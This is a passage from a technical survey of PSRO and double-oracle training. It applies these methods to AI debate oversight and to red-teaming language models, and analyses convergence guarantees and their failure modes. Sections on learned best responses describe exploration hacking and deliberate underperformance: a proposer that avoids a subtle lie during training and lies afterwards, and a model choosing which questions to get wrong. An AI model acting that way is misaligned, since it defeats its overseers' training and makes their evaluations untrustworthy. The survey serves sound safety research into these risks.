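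Resetting the weights discards the information they held about the older policies. Virtual Double Oracle, by Wang and colleagues, avoids this by giving a new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been there from the start. The strategy's total payoff against all the opponent's past mixes equals its payoff against their average, multiplied by the number of rounds, so one evaluation is enough to compute that weight. If two old policies have weights 2 and 1 and the new one's is 3, the new mix is 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, whereas a reset would give each policy 1/3.

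In Kuhn poker, Virtual Double Oracle found a population containing an equilibrium after about 20 oracle calls, compared with about 55 with resets. With an oracle that made a random move 10% of the time, it did worse than resetting in Leduc poker and in a four-card version of Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for prizes. Reducing the influence of the past by a factor of 50 gave better results there, but Wang and colleagues chose that factor after seeing the outcomes. Their bound also limits only what a player could gain by switching to a strategy the run has found, not to an undiscovered one.

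### Training the mix against an unrestricted opponent

*Anytime PSRO* searches directly for the least exploitable mix of policies in the population. One player may use only its population, while the opponent may use any strategy. The opponent's response trains against the mix, and the mix shifts towards the policies that do best against that response. A second copy of the process runs with the roles swapped. McAleer and colleagues state that, apart from approximation error, exploitability never rises from one round to the next.

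Exploitability may not fall, even with this guarantee. In round 2 of the debate game, the proposer's population is L1 and L2, and its least exploitable mix is L1 alone, which guarantees it 0.2. The critic's two checks, G and S, are equally good against L1. If the critic's oracle returns G, which is already in the population, and the proposer's oracle returns L2, nothing new enters and exploitability stays at 0.7. An exact version therefore has to break ties in favor of new strategies. Anytime PSRO is less likely to get stuck this way because its mix starts with equal weights, and S is strictly better than G whenever L2 has any weight.

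Many games also have equilibria that mix more strategies than a population can collect one by one. McAleer and colleagues illustrate this with a larger version of rock-paper-scissors, in which the strategies form a ring and each beats one neighbour and loses to the other. When the number of strategies is odd, the only equilibrium uses all of them equally, so a method that adds one unmixed strategy at a time must find every one to reach it. Their example has six strategies, which allows a smaller equilibrium that plays every second strategy with probability one third. A run that always favours the newest strategy would still collect all six.

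McAleer and colleagues' remedy, *Self-Play PSRO*, adds a mixed policy to the player's population along with the usual best response. While the opponent's response trains against the player's mix, an additional policy trains against that response, and the time-average of this policy joins the population. The additional policy learns from the same games, so it needs more computation but no extra game experience. Exploitability fell faster than with PSRO or Anytime PSRO in Leduc poker, small versions of Battleship and Goofspiel, and repeated rock-paper-scissors. However, the added policy is not guaranteed to be near an equilibrium, and a useless one makes the best mix harder to learn. Self-Play PSRO also tended to level off at a higher exploitability than Anytime PSRO, so McAleer and colleagues switched to Anytime PSRO partway through, without a principled rule for when to switch.

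### Rewarding policies for being different

Other methods change the new policy's reward instead of its opponents. The learner earns a bonus for differing from the existing population, either in behaviour (which situations it reaches and what it does there) or in results (its payoffs against each opponent). Differences in behaviour can have no strategic effect. For example, a proposer could collect twenty crude lies that differ only in wording, and the critic would learn only from the first.

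Bighashdel and colleagues cite a further objection from Yao and colleagues (2023), that most diversity measures reward covering a wider range of payoffs, which need not bring the population nearer to an equilibrium. Yao and colleagues proposed rewarding policies that enlarge the set of mixes the population can produce, because a larger set means lower population exploitability. A response trained with a bonus worth up to b may still earn as much as b less than a true best response.

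*Rectified Nash*, which David Balduzzi and colleagues designed for symmetric zero-sum games, encourages diversity through the choice of opponents. Each policy trains only against the opponents in the equilibrium that it already beats or ties with. This builds on its strengths but gives it no practice against opponents that beat it.

### Games that are not zero-sum

The argument for Nash equilibrium weakens when both players can gain or lose together, as in the debate format where the critic may agree with the proposer. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) points out that the theory behind Nash-based solvers doesn't hold outside two-player zero-sum games. A Nash equilibrium can be hard to compute, and two players may do badly if they choose strategies from different equilibria. Training can also settle on one equilibrium without exploring the rest, which Bighashdel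 and colleagues count as a second kind of overfitting.

*Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (Marris, Muller and colleagues, 2021) uses correlated equilibria instead. In its example, two drivers meet at a junction. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each driver goes with probability 1/11, so both wait 83% of the time and they crash once in 121 meetings on average. A correlated equilibrium can work like a traffic light that sends one driver or the other with equal probability, and neither gains by disobeying it.

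Joint PSRO has two versions. One trains a separate response for every policy that the signal might recommend to a player, and converges to a correlated equilibrium. The other trains one response per player and converges to a *coarse* correlated equilibrium, in which nobody gains by deciding to deviate before hearing the recommendation. If the signal might recommend any of ten policies to a player, the first version needs ten training runs for that player and the second needs one. Both convergence proofs assume exact best responses and a finite game, and the number of rounds can be exponential.

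A game usually has many correlated equilibria, so the solver needs a rule for choosing one. Marris and colleagues choose the one whose probabilities have the smallest sum of squares, which spreads the weight as evenly as the equilibrium conditions allow. This equilibrium is unique and can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the restricted game. In Trade Comm, where two players must coordinate on a trade, every solver that returned a true coarse correlated equilibrium reached the best possible total payoff, and the traditional PSRO solvers did not. The experiments used exact best responses in small games. Deploying the resulting policies also requires a trusted source of signals.

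### Choosing the strategy that most improves the population

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, prove a worst-case result for all solvers that use only the restricted game's payoffs. For any such solver, any starting strategy and any N, there is a game with N strategies in which the solver either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add all N strategies first. They build the game from the mixes that the solver produces. Each new strategy is the best response to the current mix, was not a best response to any earlier mix, and beats every strategy before it. The last strategy beats all the others, so it is the equilibrium, and the solver finds it last. In one version of the game, a solver with access to the full payoffs would need only three rounds.

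Their method, Global PSRO, tests several candidates before adding one:

1. It forms a pool of mixes over the population, one from an ordinary solver and the rest at random.
2. A single network, which receives the mix as an input, learns a response to each of them.
3. For each response, the method estimates what the population exploitability would be if that response were added.
4. It adds the response with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent's response that it trained while making the estimate.

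Every method in the comparison ran for the same number of environment steps. The figures are estimates of population exploitability for 13-card Goofspiel, averaged over four runs. Zhang and colleagues average the two players' gains, so their figures are half the sum.

| Method | 19.2 million steps | 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.046 |
| PSRO, restricted equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.193 |
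| PSRO, α-Rank | 0.459 | 0.178 |
| PSRO, equal weights | 0.500 | 0.230 |
| PSRO, projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.366 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.191 |
| Best version with a diversity bonus | 0.554 | 0.149 |
| Best version with one shared network | 0.244 | 0.132 |

Global PSRO ended with about a third of the exploitability of the next-best method. The final differences between the restricted equilibrium, α-Rank and Anytime PSRO were smaller than the variation between runs. Forced exploration did worst, so the arguments against training on the restricted equilibrium don't show that every alternative is better. The exploitability estimates come from learned opponents, and a stronger opponent might exploit any of these populations more.

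Zhang and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method in smaller games. Results fell most when they used only the ordinary solver's mix, or when they picked a candidate at random from the pool. Replacing the estimates with exact values helped only a little. In Kuhn poker the restricted equilibrium was competitive and sometimes slightly better, which they attribute to the restricted game quickly coming to resemble the full one.

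### Which choices keep the guarantee

The table below compares the methods for finite games with exact best responses. The games are two-player and zero-sum except in the row for Joint PSRO.

| Method | Does it reach an equilibrium of the full game? |
|---|---|
| Restricted equilibrium | Yes, after finitely many rounds |
| Equal weights on all past responses | Yes, in the limit, often slowly |
| Minimum weights | Not always, unless the minimum shrinks to zero |
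| Online Double Oracle | Yes, in the limit, at a rate set by the population size |
| Anytime PSRO | Yes, if ties favour new strategies |
| Diversity bonus | Only to within the size of the bonus |
| Joint PSRO | Yes, but a correlated or coarse correlated one |
| Global PSRO | Yes, if the pool always includes the restricted equilibrium's mix and that candidate wins ties |

A user can add a convergence guarantee to a fast method that lacks one, with little extra computation. Every tenth round, say, the run adds best responses to the restricted game's equilibrium, and it can train against any opponents in the other nine. If those responses are exact, the proof that double oracle stops at an equilibrium covers those rounds.

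## What is guaranteed when the best response is only learned

The guarantees described so far assume that each oracle returns a true best response. RL returns the best policy that a training run found, which may be worse than a true best response. A weaker guarantee still holds, but it depends on two numbers that nobody can measure in a large game.

### The approximate guarantee

In the notation of the exact proof, the oracles return the responses x′ and y′ to the mixes q and p, and the proposer's win rates are hi = U(x′, q) and lo = U(p, y′). The *reported gap* is hi − lo. Suppose the proposer's response falls short of the best one by at most ε₁, and the critic's by at most ε₂. Then

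max over x of U(x, q) ≤ hi + ε₁,

min over y of U(p, y) ≥ lo − ε₂.

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves the exploitability of the pair on the left, so

exploitability ≤ reported gap + ε₁ + ε₂.

The reported gap is never larger than the exploitability, because no learned response earns more than the best response. With a reported gap of 0.01, ε₁ = 0.02 and ε₂ = 0.03, the exploitability lies between 0.01 and 0.06.

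When a run stops because neither response beats the current mix, the proposer can gain at most ε₁ by switching and the critic at most ε₂. Dinh and colleagues state that when both numbers equal ε, double oracle ends at an ε-Nash equilibrium. They also show that with ε-best responses, the average regret of their online version is at most ε in the limit. *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* (2023) covers games with infinitely many strategies. Its algorithm uses ε-best responses to reach an equilibrium up to a constant multiple of ε, provided it needs only finitely many oracle calls.

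The bound depends only on the responses to the final pair of mixes. A poor response in an early round may add rounds, but its error doesn't loosen the bound. A user can therefore keep early training short and use most of the training budget on the last two responses.

Since hi and lo are averages over simulated matches, they have sampling error. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 5,500 matches for each are enough to put both within 0.02 of their true values with 95% probability, so the bound grows by 0.04. More matches would shrink that term but not ε₁ or ε₂.

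To compute ε₁, one needs the win rate of the true best response to q. Anyone who had that number for both players could compute the exploitability directly and wouldn't need the bound. Without it, all that is certain is that win rates lie between 0 and 1, so ε₁ is at most 1 − hi and ε₂ at most lo. Putting these into the bound gives

(hi − lo) + (1 − hi) + lo = 1,

which is true of every pair of strategies in every such game.

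In a game as small as Leduc poker, a program can find both numbers. No theorem gives them for a neural network trained by RL, as UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out in an outline of its alignment research. Learning theory can show that training gets close to the optimum, but only for convex problems, where every downhill path leads to the same lowest level, and training a neural network is not a convex problem.

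### A run that misses the subtle lie

Suppose the proposer's oracle in the debate game is exact except that it never returns the subtle lie (L2). The critic's oracle is exact. The run starts from the crude lie (L1) and the generic check (G), and ties go to strategies already in the population.

| Round | Proposer's population | Critic's population | Restricted equilibrium | Proposer's response | Critic's response | Reported gap | Exploitability |
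|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L1 | G | L1 against G | H, wins 0.6 | G, proposer wins 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | H, L1 | G | H against G | H, wins 0.6 | G, proposer wins 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |

Neither response in round 2 is new, so the run stops with honesty (H) against the generic check (G). In both rounds, the exploitability exceeds the reported gap by exactly ε₁ = 0.3, the difference between the 0.9 that L2 would win against G and the 0.6 that H wins.

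The exact proof now fails at the claim that U(x, q) ≤ hi for every proposer strategy x, because hi is 0.6 and U(L2, G) is 0.9. McMahan and colleagues take the same step in the original proof, where they conclude from one response that no other strategy could have done better. The corresponding claim for the critic is still true, since no check holds an honest proposer below 0.6. So the run finds the correct value of the game and the proposer's equilibrium strategy, but it gets the critic's strategy wrong, although it was the proposer's oracle that failed.

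Training never gave the critic an incentive to learn the targeted check (S), which does better than the generic check only against L2. More training would not have helped, because the critic's oracle was already exact.

If the critic's oracle had broken a tie in favour of S, the critic's population would contain both checks, and any mix of them would be an equilibrium of the restricted game against H. The exploitability would be between 0 and 0.3, depending on how often the critic played S, but the reported gap would be 0 in every case, so you could not tell from it whether the run had ended safely.

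If instead the critic's oracle never returns S and the proposer's oracle is exact, the run stops in round 2 with L2 against G. The reported gap is again 0, but the exploitability is 0.8 and the proposer lies in every answer. Comparing a sample of answers with known truths would reveal this failure, but not the one in the run that missed L2, because the proposer there is honest.

Experiments that simulate learning errors with random noise don't capture either case. In their poker tests, Dinh and colleagues simulated learned responses by randomly perturbing exact ones. An oracle with random errors would eventually return L2, but the oracle here misses it every time.

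### Equilibrium among limited players

Honesty against the generic check can be a *resource-bounded Nash equilibrium*, even though it is not an equilibrium of the full game. *GANGs* (Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues, 2017) introduced this concept for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces fake data and a classifier tries to tell them from real data. Each player has a set of strategies it can compute with its limited resources, and its resource-bounded best response is the best strategy in that set. A pair of mixes is a resource-bounded equilibrium if neither player finds anything better than what it already plays when it uses its oracle once against the other's mix. If the proposer can compute only H and L1, then H against G is such an equilibrium.

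The paper's successor, *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues, 2018), proves that double oracle with limited oracles ends at such a pair. As with exact oracles, it must stop because it eventually runs out of new strategies. When it stops, the two responses together gain nothing over the current mixes. Neither response can do worse than its player's mix, because every strategy in that mix came from the same oracle, so neither gains anything on its own. If both oracles are within ε of the best response, the result is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the full game, as before.

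This proof needs an oracle that reliably returns the best strategy it can compute. RL runs start from random weights, so their results vary. For such oracles, Oliehoek and colleagues discard any response that fails to beat the current mix and continue for a fixed number of rounds. The end point then shows only that those particular searches failed to find a better response. If a training run finds the subtle lie 5% of the time, ten independent runs will all miss it about 60% of the time.

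Oliehoek and colleagues also tested how exploitable their finished solutions were. They trained GANs on small artificial datasets of clustered points, then trained new networks to attack each result and measured how much the attackers could win. Their own method builds a mixture of very small networks, with 153 parameters in each generator–classifier pair. On a dataset of nine clusters, against attackers with 453 parameters, the mixture became less exploitable as it grew. Ordinary GANs remained very exploitable even when they had more parameters. The mixture's exploitability stayed near zero against more complex attackers, while an ordinary GAN lost even to simple ones.

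These results give some reason to hope that a population trained against weak responses will hold up against stronger ones. But the attackers also learned by gradient descent and might have missed the same things as the oracles. The measured exploitability is a lower bound on the true value and can even be negative, which Oliehoek and colleagues interpret as "robust up to our computational resources to attack it".

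A version of the critic's problem also appeared in early runs. The classifier had been trained on fake points only where the current generators put them. It gave high scores to narrow beams running out into empty space, and the next generator moved its points to another part of that space. The generator gains little by producing the training examples the classifier most needs, just as an honest proposer gives the critic no practice against subtle lies.

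### If future opponents are equally limited

One defence of this end point is that a weakness nobody can find does no harm. If no proposer ever finds the subtle lie, the exploitability of 0.3 has no practical effect. Cryptography relies on a similar principle, since a code only has to resist attackers with a feasible amount of computing power. But cryptographers can estimate how the time needed to break a code grows with the length of its key, and nobody has a comparable estimate of how hard a lie is to find.

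Opponents with the same resources can also get different results. If each search has a 5% chance of finding the lie, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of twenty independent searches will find it. A critic that oversees many copies of a model, or many separately trained models, therefore has to hold up against the one whose search goes best.

The defence also fails if the critic stays in use after stronger proposers arrive. Consider the version of the debate game with 100 grades of subtle lie, in which each check catches every lie up to its own grade. Suppose the oracles can reach grade 40 and ties go to the lowest grade. The run ends with H against the grade-40 check, and a proposer that reaches grade 41 wins 0.9 instead of 0.6. With enough extra computing power to reach grade 99, the oracles would rule out 59 more lies, but the lie at grade 100 would still gain 0.3, so the exploitability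 would be the same. Oliehoek and colleagues make the same distinction for their algorithm, in which each round makes a player secure against more of the opponent's strategies but need not improve the worst-case payoff.

If players' computing resources can keep growing, a game may have no equilibrium. Halpern, Pass and Reichman (2018), in *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players*, construct a zero-sum game in which both players receive the same puzzles, in order of increasing difficulty, and compete to solve more of them. To solve a puzzle, a player must find an input that produces a given output of a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Assuming such functions exist, a player with polynomially more running time solves more puzzles, so one player can always gain by running longer, and not even an approximate equilibrium exists. Halpern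 and colleagues compare this to Bitcoin mining, where competitors keep buying better machines.

They also give an example in which two players with the same fixed limit on computing steps play matching pennies, and the one with more steps left over earns a bonus. Generating a random bit uses up steps, so each player wants to avoid randomising. But a predictable player loses at matching pennies, so again no equilibrium exists.

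Neither example contradicts the proof that double oracle with limited oracles stops. The proof assumes that a finite set of computable strategies is fixed in advance and that the algorithm does the mixing, so mixing doesn't count against the players' computational limits. These conditions are reasonable for a single training run, but much less so for a critic that must stay reliable over several generations of models, each trained with a larger budget than the last.

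### Why training misses a response

A learner can miss a response for several reasons, and extra computing power cures only some of them.

| Cause | Would more episodes help? | Would a larger network help? |
|---|---|---|
| Training stopped too early | Yes | Not needed |
| Local optimum | Only if new runs start elsewhere | Not reliably |
| Unlikely first steps | Yes, but the number needed can be enormous | Not by itself |
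| Limited capacity | No | Yes |
| Exploration hacking | Not reliably | No, and it may make the problem worse |

In the simplest case, training stops while the policy is still improving. The reward curve is often still rising at that point, and continuing the run solves the problem.

**Local optimum.** A policy is at a local optimum if every small change lowers its reward. Suppose an honest proposer could reach a subtle lie only by way of clumsier lies that win 0.2. Each small step toward the subtle lie earns less than the 0.6 the proposer already gets, so training pushes it back. Oliehoek and colleagues argue that more computing power alone may not solve this problem, because it comes from taking small steps. Mixing avoids the problem only after the oracle has produced the subtle lie and it has joined the population. Moving a little probability onto the lie then raises the proposer's average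 reward immediately.

**Unlikely first steps.** Here the lie would earn a high reward the first time the policy tried it, but the policy almost never does. Suppose it tries the lie once in a million episodes. In 250,000 episodes, the largest number per round in Lanctot and colleagues' poker experiments, the lie has about a 22% chance of appearing. A 95% chance takes about three million episodes. If the lie needs five particular steps, each with a probability of 1%, a 95% chance takes about 30 billion episodes.

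GRPO, a common RL algorithm for language models, compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt and makes the better ones more probable. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the policy always gives the same answer, the rewards are equal and provide no training signal. A proposer that has settled on one honest answer to each question therefore learns nothing from GRPO.

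Some networks are too small to represent the best response. Training them longer can't help, but a larger network might succeed. Limited capacity is therefore the cause of failure most likely to disappear with a new generation of models, and the weakness it hid can then be exploited.

A model may also avoid a strategy on purpose. Jang and colleagues define **exploration hacking** as strategically altering exploration during RL to influence the outcome of training. In their formal version, the model almost never produces the behaviour that training is meant to reinforce, but a similar prompt or a slight change to the weights would bring it out. This is evidence that the model is capable of the behaviour, which distinguishes exploration hacking from limited capacity.

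In the debate game, a proposer that knows the subtle lie could answer honestly throughout training, giving up 0.3 per question, and the critic would never learn the targeted check. After training, the proposer could lie and win 90% of the time. The record of the run would match the table above, including the reported gap of 0. Longer training might not fix this, because the proposer can keep avoiding the lie. A critic that wanted lies to pass could withhold the targeted check in the same way.

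Jang and colleagues tested whether models can resist training like this by fine-tuning language models to underperform deliberately on particular biosecurity or AI research tasks. Further RL failed to recover the hidden skills, though the models kept their performance on other tasks. Supervised training on ordinary examples quickly brought the skills back, so the models still had the capacity. In earlier work, RL had largely recovered skills from models that hid them by imitating a weaker model, so a deliberate strategy of underperformance seems harder for RL to undo than imitation.

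Researchers built that behaviour into the models, so the experiment shows that it is possible but not that it arises by itself. Jang and colleagues also found that some frontier models reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they have enough information about how their training works. The models did so more often when they picked up this information from their surroundings than when the instructions gave it to them. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models can already form such plans and are held back by a weak tendency to act on them. That is limited reassurance, because the tendency can change from one model to the next.

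The reward curve doesn't reliably expose the problem either. It stays flat if the model avoids every rewarded behaviour. But a model can also let its reward rise and settle on a mediocre policy, or earn nearly full reward while avoiding only the behaviour its developers wanted. UK AISI therefore counts exploration hacking among the open problems for debate. Its theory describes the game's equilibria, and UK AISI says some further reason is needed to believe that a converged training run has reached one. It expects that reason to require some understanding of the model's internals.

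### Small averages can hide concentrated errors

Even if someone could show that ε₁ is small, the guarantee would concern the average over all questions. Suppose the proposer's questions fall equally into six topics, and the subtle lie works on only one of them. A proposer who is honest on five topics and lies on the sixth wins

(5 × 0.6 + 0.9) / 6 = 0.65

against the generic check, compared with 0.6 for complete honesty. An oracle that misses this strategy is within 0.05 of the best response, and double oracle may stop at H against G with an exploitability of only 0.05. Yet on the sixth topic, the proposer could still gain 0.3 on every question.

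The guarantee also limits the proposer's gain on any single topic, because the proposer sees the question before answering and could change its behaviour on that topic alone. If it can gain at most ε on average over all questions, it can gain at most ε/f on average on a topic that makes up a share f of them. With ε = 0.05, that limit is 0.3 for a topic that makes up a sixth of the questions and 0.5 for one that makes up a tenth. For a topic that makes up 5% or less, the limit is at least 1, so it doesn't rule out any possible gain.

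Small topics are also hard to find by testing. It takes about 750 matches per strategy for the difference between win rates of 0.65 and 0.6 to be twice its standard error. On the sixth topic alone, where the win rates are 0.9 and 0.6, about 15 matches per strategy would be enough, but the tester would have to know which topic to look at.

Standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as randomly distributed across questions. UK AISI warns that the worst case for safety is a capable model that controls which questions it gets wrong. A model allowed to err on 5% of questions could be right about everything people check and wrong about the questions that matter most to it. A bound on the average win rate therefore gives little protection where a single dishonest answer could do serious damage. UK AISI is also concerned that human judges may be reliably wrong on certain questions. It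 hopes for a debate protocol that keeps debaters from exploiting those questions even when nobody knows which ones they are.

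## Setting up an oversight game as a growing population

To run PSRO on a debate, a developer has to decide what counts as a strategy, who sets the payoffs and what each player is rewarded for. These decisions determine the equilibrium before training starts, so a better oracle can't correct a mistake in them.

### Strategies and payoffs in a debate

In the simplest version, each player's population is a list of trained models. An entry in the payoff table is the proposer's average reward when two models, one from each list, debate a fixed set of questions under fixed rules before a fixed judge. A strategy is therefore a whole model, not its behaviour on one question. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* also treats a strategy as a whole policy, so two debaters are at equilibrium when neither can raise its expected payoff by adopting a different policy.

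A researcher can also build a restricted game for a single question. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, did this in 2026 to study debate without the expense of RL. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, and a weaker model scored the resulting debates. The critic reads the solution before replying, so the researchers could work backwards, first finding the critiques that hurt each solution most and then favouring the solutions that survived them best. The number of draws sets how hard a player optimises. For example, a best-of-10 critic uses the most damaging of ten random critiques. Unlike double oracle, this method samples all its strategies at the start, so a solution that the model doesn't write in 50 attempts never enters the game. Each question took about 52,500 calls to the debating model and cost roughly $500.

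### A frozen judge or one that learns

A payoff table is valid only for the judge that produced it. Kenton and colleagues froze their judge throughout training, and a PSRO run that did the same could keep its old entries. After an update to the judge, every pair of policies has to debate again, which takes millions of debates for a table of 20 policies a side. A developer could skip this after a small update, because the gap of an existing pair grows by at most twice the largest change in any win rate, but a useful update changes win rates a lot. For example, in the debate game, a judge that learned to follow the targeted check could halve how often the critic needs to use it.

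Freezing the judge also causes a problem, because the debaters learn its weaknesses. When Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer without a critic, it began adding remarks to its solutions that imitated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its answers contained such remarks 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Over the run, the judge's written verdicts shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

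*Prover–verifier training* makes the judge a player. A prover writes solutions, and a verifier learns from labelled examples to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Training alternates between teaching the verifier on solutions from frozen provers and teaching the prover to get its solutions approved by the frozen verifier. The verifier takes the critic's place, and choosing which provers supply its examples amounts to choosing a meta-strategy. A verifier trained only on the newest prover's solutions may forget how to catch older provers' tricks. The labels tie the verifier's reward to the truth, which a debate judge's verdicts don't do, but the method needs questions with known answers, while debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows.

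Kenton and colleagues ran something close to the verifier's half of one round. They froze a proposer and trained a second model on its solutions, using the correct answers. When they rewarded that model for classifying solutions itself, it learned to do so reasonably well on questions it had not trained on. When they rewarded it for convincing the frozen judge of the right verdict, it improved slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been too noisy to learn from, or too resistant to changing its first assessment. Either way, a critic can correctly classify an answer as wrong and still fail to convince the judge.

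It also matters whether the judge is a person. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports this result from an experiment in which each human participant judged a single debate. A payoff table filled in by a weak AI judge may therefore be a poor guide to the payoffs human judges would produce.

### What each player is paid for

A solver returns the equilibrium that the payoffs create, even if the designers didn't intend it. Suppose that the targeted check (S) leaves the critic less room for the small complaints that sometimes win against an honest answer. Honesty (H) now wins 0.65 against S instead of 0.6, and the rest of the debate game's table stays the same. Let the proposer tell the subtle lie (L2) with probability x and answer honestly otherwise. It wins

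0.6 + 0.3x against the generic check (G), and

0.65 − 0.55x against S.

The proposer's guarantee is the smaller of the two, and it is largest when they are equal, at x = 0.05/0.85 = 1/17. The critic plays S with probability 6/17, and the value of the game is about 0.618. This is the only equilibrium, so a proposer trained perfectly in this game lies in about 6% of its answers. If it never lied, the critic would do better to drop S, and lying would then have a payoff of 0.9.

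Double oracle with exact best responses finds this mix quickly. Starting from H and G, its exploitability is 0.3, then 0.8, then 0, and it stops in the third round with a proof that the solution is correct. The proof doesn't establish that the proposer is honest. In the earlier case where sampling error led the proposer to lie, more debates made the lie rarer. Here the payoffs are exact, so only a change of rules would make lying rarer. If using S against an honest answer lowers the critic's payoff by c, the proposer lies with probability c/(0.8 + c), which is about 1% for c = 0.01 and 20% for c = 0.2.

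A change in the other direction removes lying from the equilibrium. If honesty won 0.58 against S, the critic would strictly prefer S even against a proposer who never lied. H against S would then be the only equilibrium, and the critic could no longer drop the check without lowering its payoff. A designer could aim for this by giving the critic a little extra credit for a specific objection. The danger is that the judge would give the same credit to specific objections that are false.

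The penalty could also apply to the critic alone. Kenton and colleagues, for example, deduct reward from a critic that exceeds its word limit, without giving the proposer anything. Suppose S reduces the critic's reward by 0.05 in this way and the proposer's win rates are those of the original table. At equilibrium, the proposer lies 1/16 of the time, and the outcome is similar. But the game is no longer zero-sum, so a developer would need a solver designed for general-sum games instead of the linear program for zero-sum games.

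### One model or two

The two players can be separate networks or one network with two sets of instructions. Kenton and colleagues used one network, which plays the proposer in roughly half of each training batch and the critic in the other half, with both halves updating the same weights. This halved the memory needed compared with separate networks, but they acknowledge that the roles may interfere with each other's learning. To keep training stable, they used a quarter of the learning rate from single-player training.

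In a population, using one model for both roles halves the number of networks to store, since each round adds one model instead of two. The developer then has to make sure that the new model trains only against frozen copies of earlier models, whether it is practising as proposer or as critic. If it plays against itself, its opponent changes with every update.

Sharing weights also gives the critic access to the proposer's knowledge, which should help it expose a lie that the proposer recognises as one. But the two roles probably share blind spots too. A lie that the model has never thought of is missing from both populations, and a model that is trying to get a lie accepted can deliberately underperform in both roles.

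### What self-play forgets

In ordinary self-play, each player trains against the current version of the other, and earlier versions disappear. The variant in which honesty wins 0.65 against S shows what can go wrong. Suppose the players take turns, and each one switches to its best response to the other's latest strategy:

1. The critic plays G, so the proposer switches to L2 and wins 0.9.
2. The critic switches to S, which cuts the proposer's win rate to 0.1.
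3. The proposer switches to H and wins 0.65.
4. The critic switches back to G, which cuts this to 0.6, and the cycle starts again.

The proposer tells the subtle lie half the time, and play never settles. Double oracle stops this cycling by keeping all four strategies and computing the mix in which the proposer lies 1/17 of the time.

Neural networks change gradually, so a critic may retain some old skills even if nothing rewards them. Reward curves can't show whether this happens, because in self-play they may be flat while both players keep changing. Kenton and colleagues tested it more directly by saving versions of the model throughout training and having the proposer from one point debate critics from slightly earlier and later points. Later proposers did better against the same critic for roughly the first 40% of training, and later critics did better against the same proposer for roughly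 the first 25%. After that they found no consistent improvement and no clear cycling.

These opponents were only 5% of the training run apart, which makes slow forgetting hard to see. In a slow cycle, each version beats the one just before it, so comparing neighbours would show steady progress. A payoff table of widely spaced versions would show whether the final critic can still catch the lies of a much earlier proposer. Anyone who has saved those versions can fill in the table without further training. With five versions of each player, Hoeffding's inequality implies that about 35,000 debates in total are enough to estimate every entry to within 0.05 with 95% probability.

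Keeping old opponents helps little if the solver gives them little weight, and Hennes and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium in their games often put most of its weight on the newest and strongest program.

### Red teaming with populations, and after

Research on red teaming language models has gone further with populations than research on debate. In red teaming, one model (the red team) writes prompts intended to draw harmful responses from another (the blue team). *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) bases its method directly on double oracle and PSRO. Both teams used language models with about three billion parameters. Each game was a dialogue of three exchanges, in which the first prompt came from a dataset and the red team wrote the next two. A separate model, trained on human safety judgements, scored every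 response for toxicity. The red team's reward was this score plus a bonus for varied attacks, and the blue team's reward was the negative of the red team's.

Over 15 rounds, the measured exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 on the scale of the toxicity scores. The share of opening prompts that drew a harmful response fell from 52% to 1%, and the final attackers succeeded about 10% of the time against the final defenders. The best responses were learned, so 0.8 is only a lower bound on exploitability. The convergence proof requires the bonus for variety to shrink to zero.

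Ma and colleagues compared their method with training one team against a single fixed opponent. The scores below are averages, and a positive score means the responses were harmful.

| Red team | Blue team | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Trained against that red team | −9.65 |
| From the population | Trained against a fixed red team | +7.43 |
| Trained against a fixed blue team | That blue team | +10.02 |
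| Trained against a fixed blue team | From the population | −6.90 |

Each policy trained against a single opponent beat that opponent but then lost to an opponent from the population. This is evidence that a best response to a single opponent can be easy to exploit. It doesn't show that training against a population works better than self-play, because only one team was learning in these baselines.

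More recent work has mostly studied the game between a current attacker and a current defender. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains one model in both roles and proves that at a Nash equilibrium the defender's response to any prompt is safe, meaning its reward is at least zero on a scale from −1 to 1. This follows if the defender always has a safe response available, such as a refusal. The defender can then guarantee a reward of at least zero, so its equilibrium reward is at least zero. The attacker's equilibrium prompts are the ones that lower this reward the most, so no other prompt can bring it below zero.

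The theorem assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, and it defines safety by the reward model's scores. *MAGIC* (2026) points out a further limit, which is that the theorem covers only the average response. If a defender's responses to a prompt score 1 nine times in ten and −1 otherwise, they average 0.8, so the defender counts as safe even though one response in ten is harmful. *MAGIC* trains a separate attacker and defender in alternating phases. It models the defender as responding after seeing the prompt, and its theorem covers every response the defender might give at equilibrium. This theorem also assumes that training reaches an equilibrium.

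*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) drops the zero-sum structure and gives the attacker and defender separate objectives. If each policy is a table with its own entry for every prompt, each player's problem has exactly one solution, so the game has exactly one equilibrium. The defender's solution doesn't depend on the attacker, because the defender can optimise its response to each prompt separately. But if the defender is a neural network, training it on one prompt changes its responses to others. The attacker then matters a great deal, because it determines which prompts the defender trains on.

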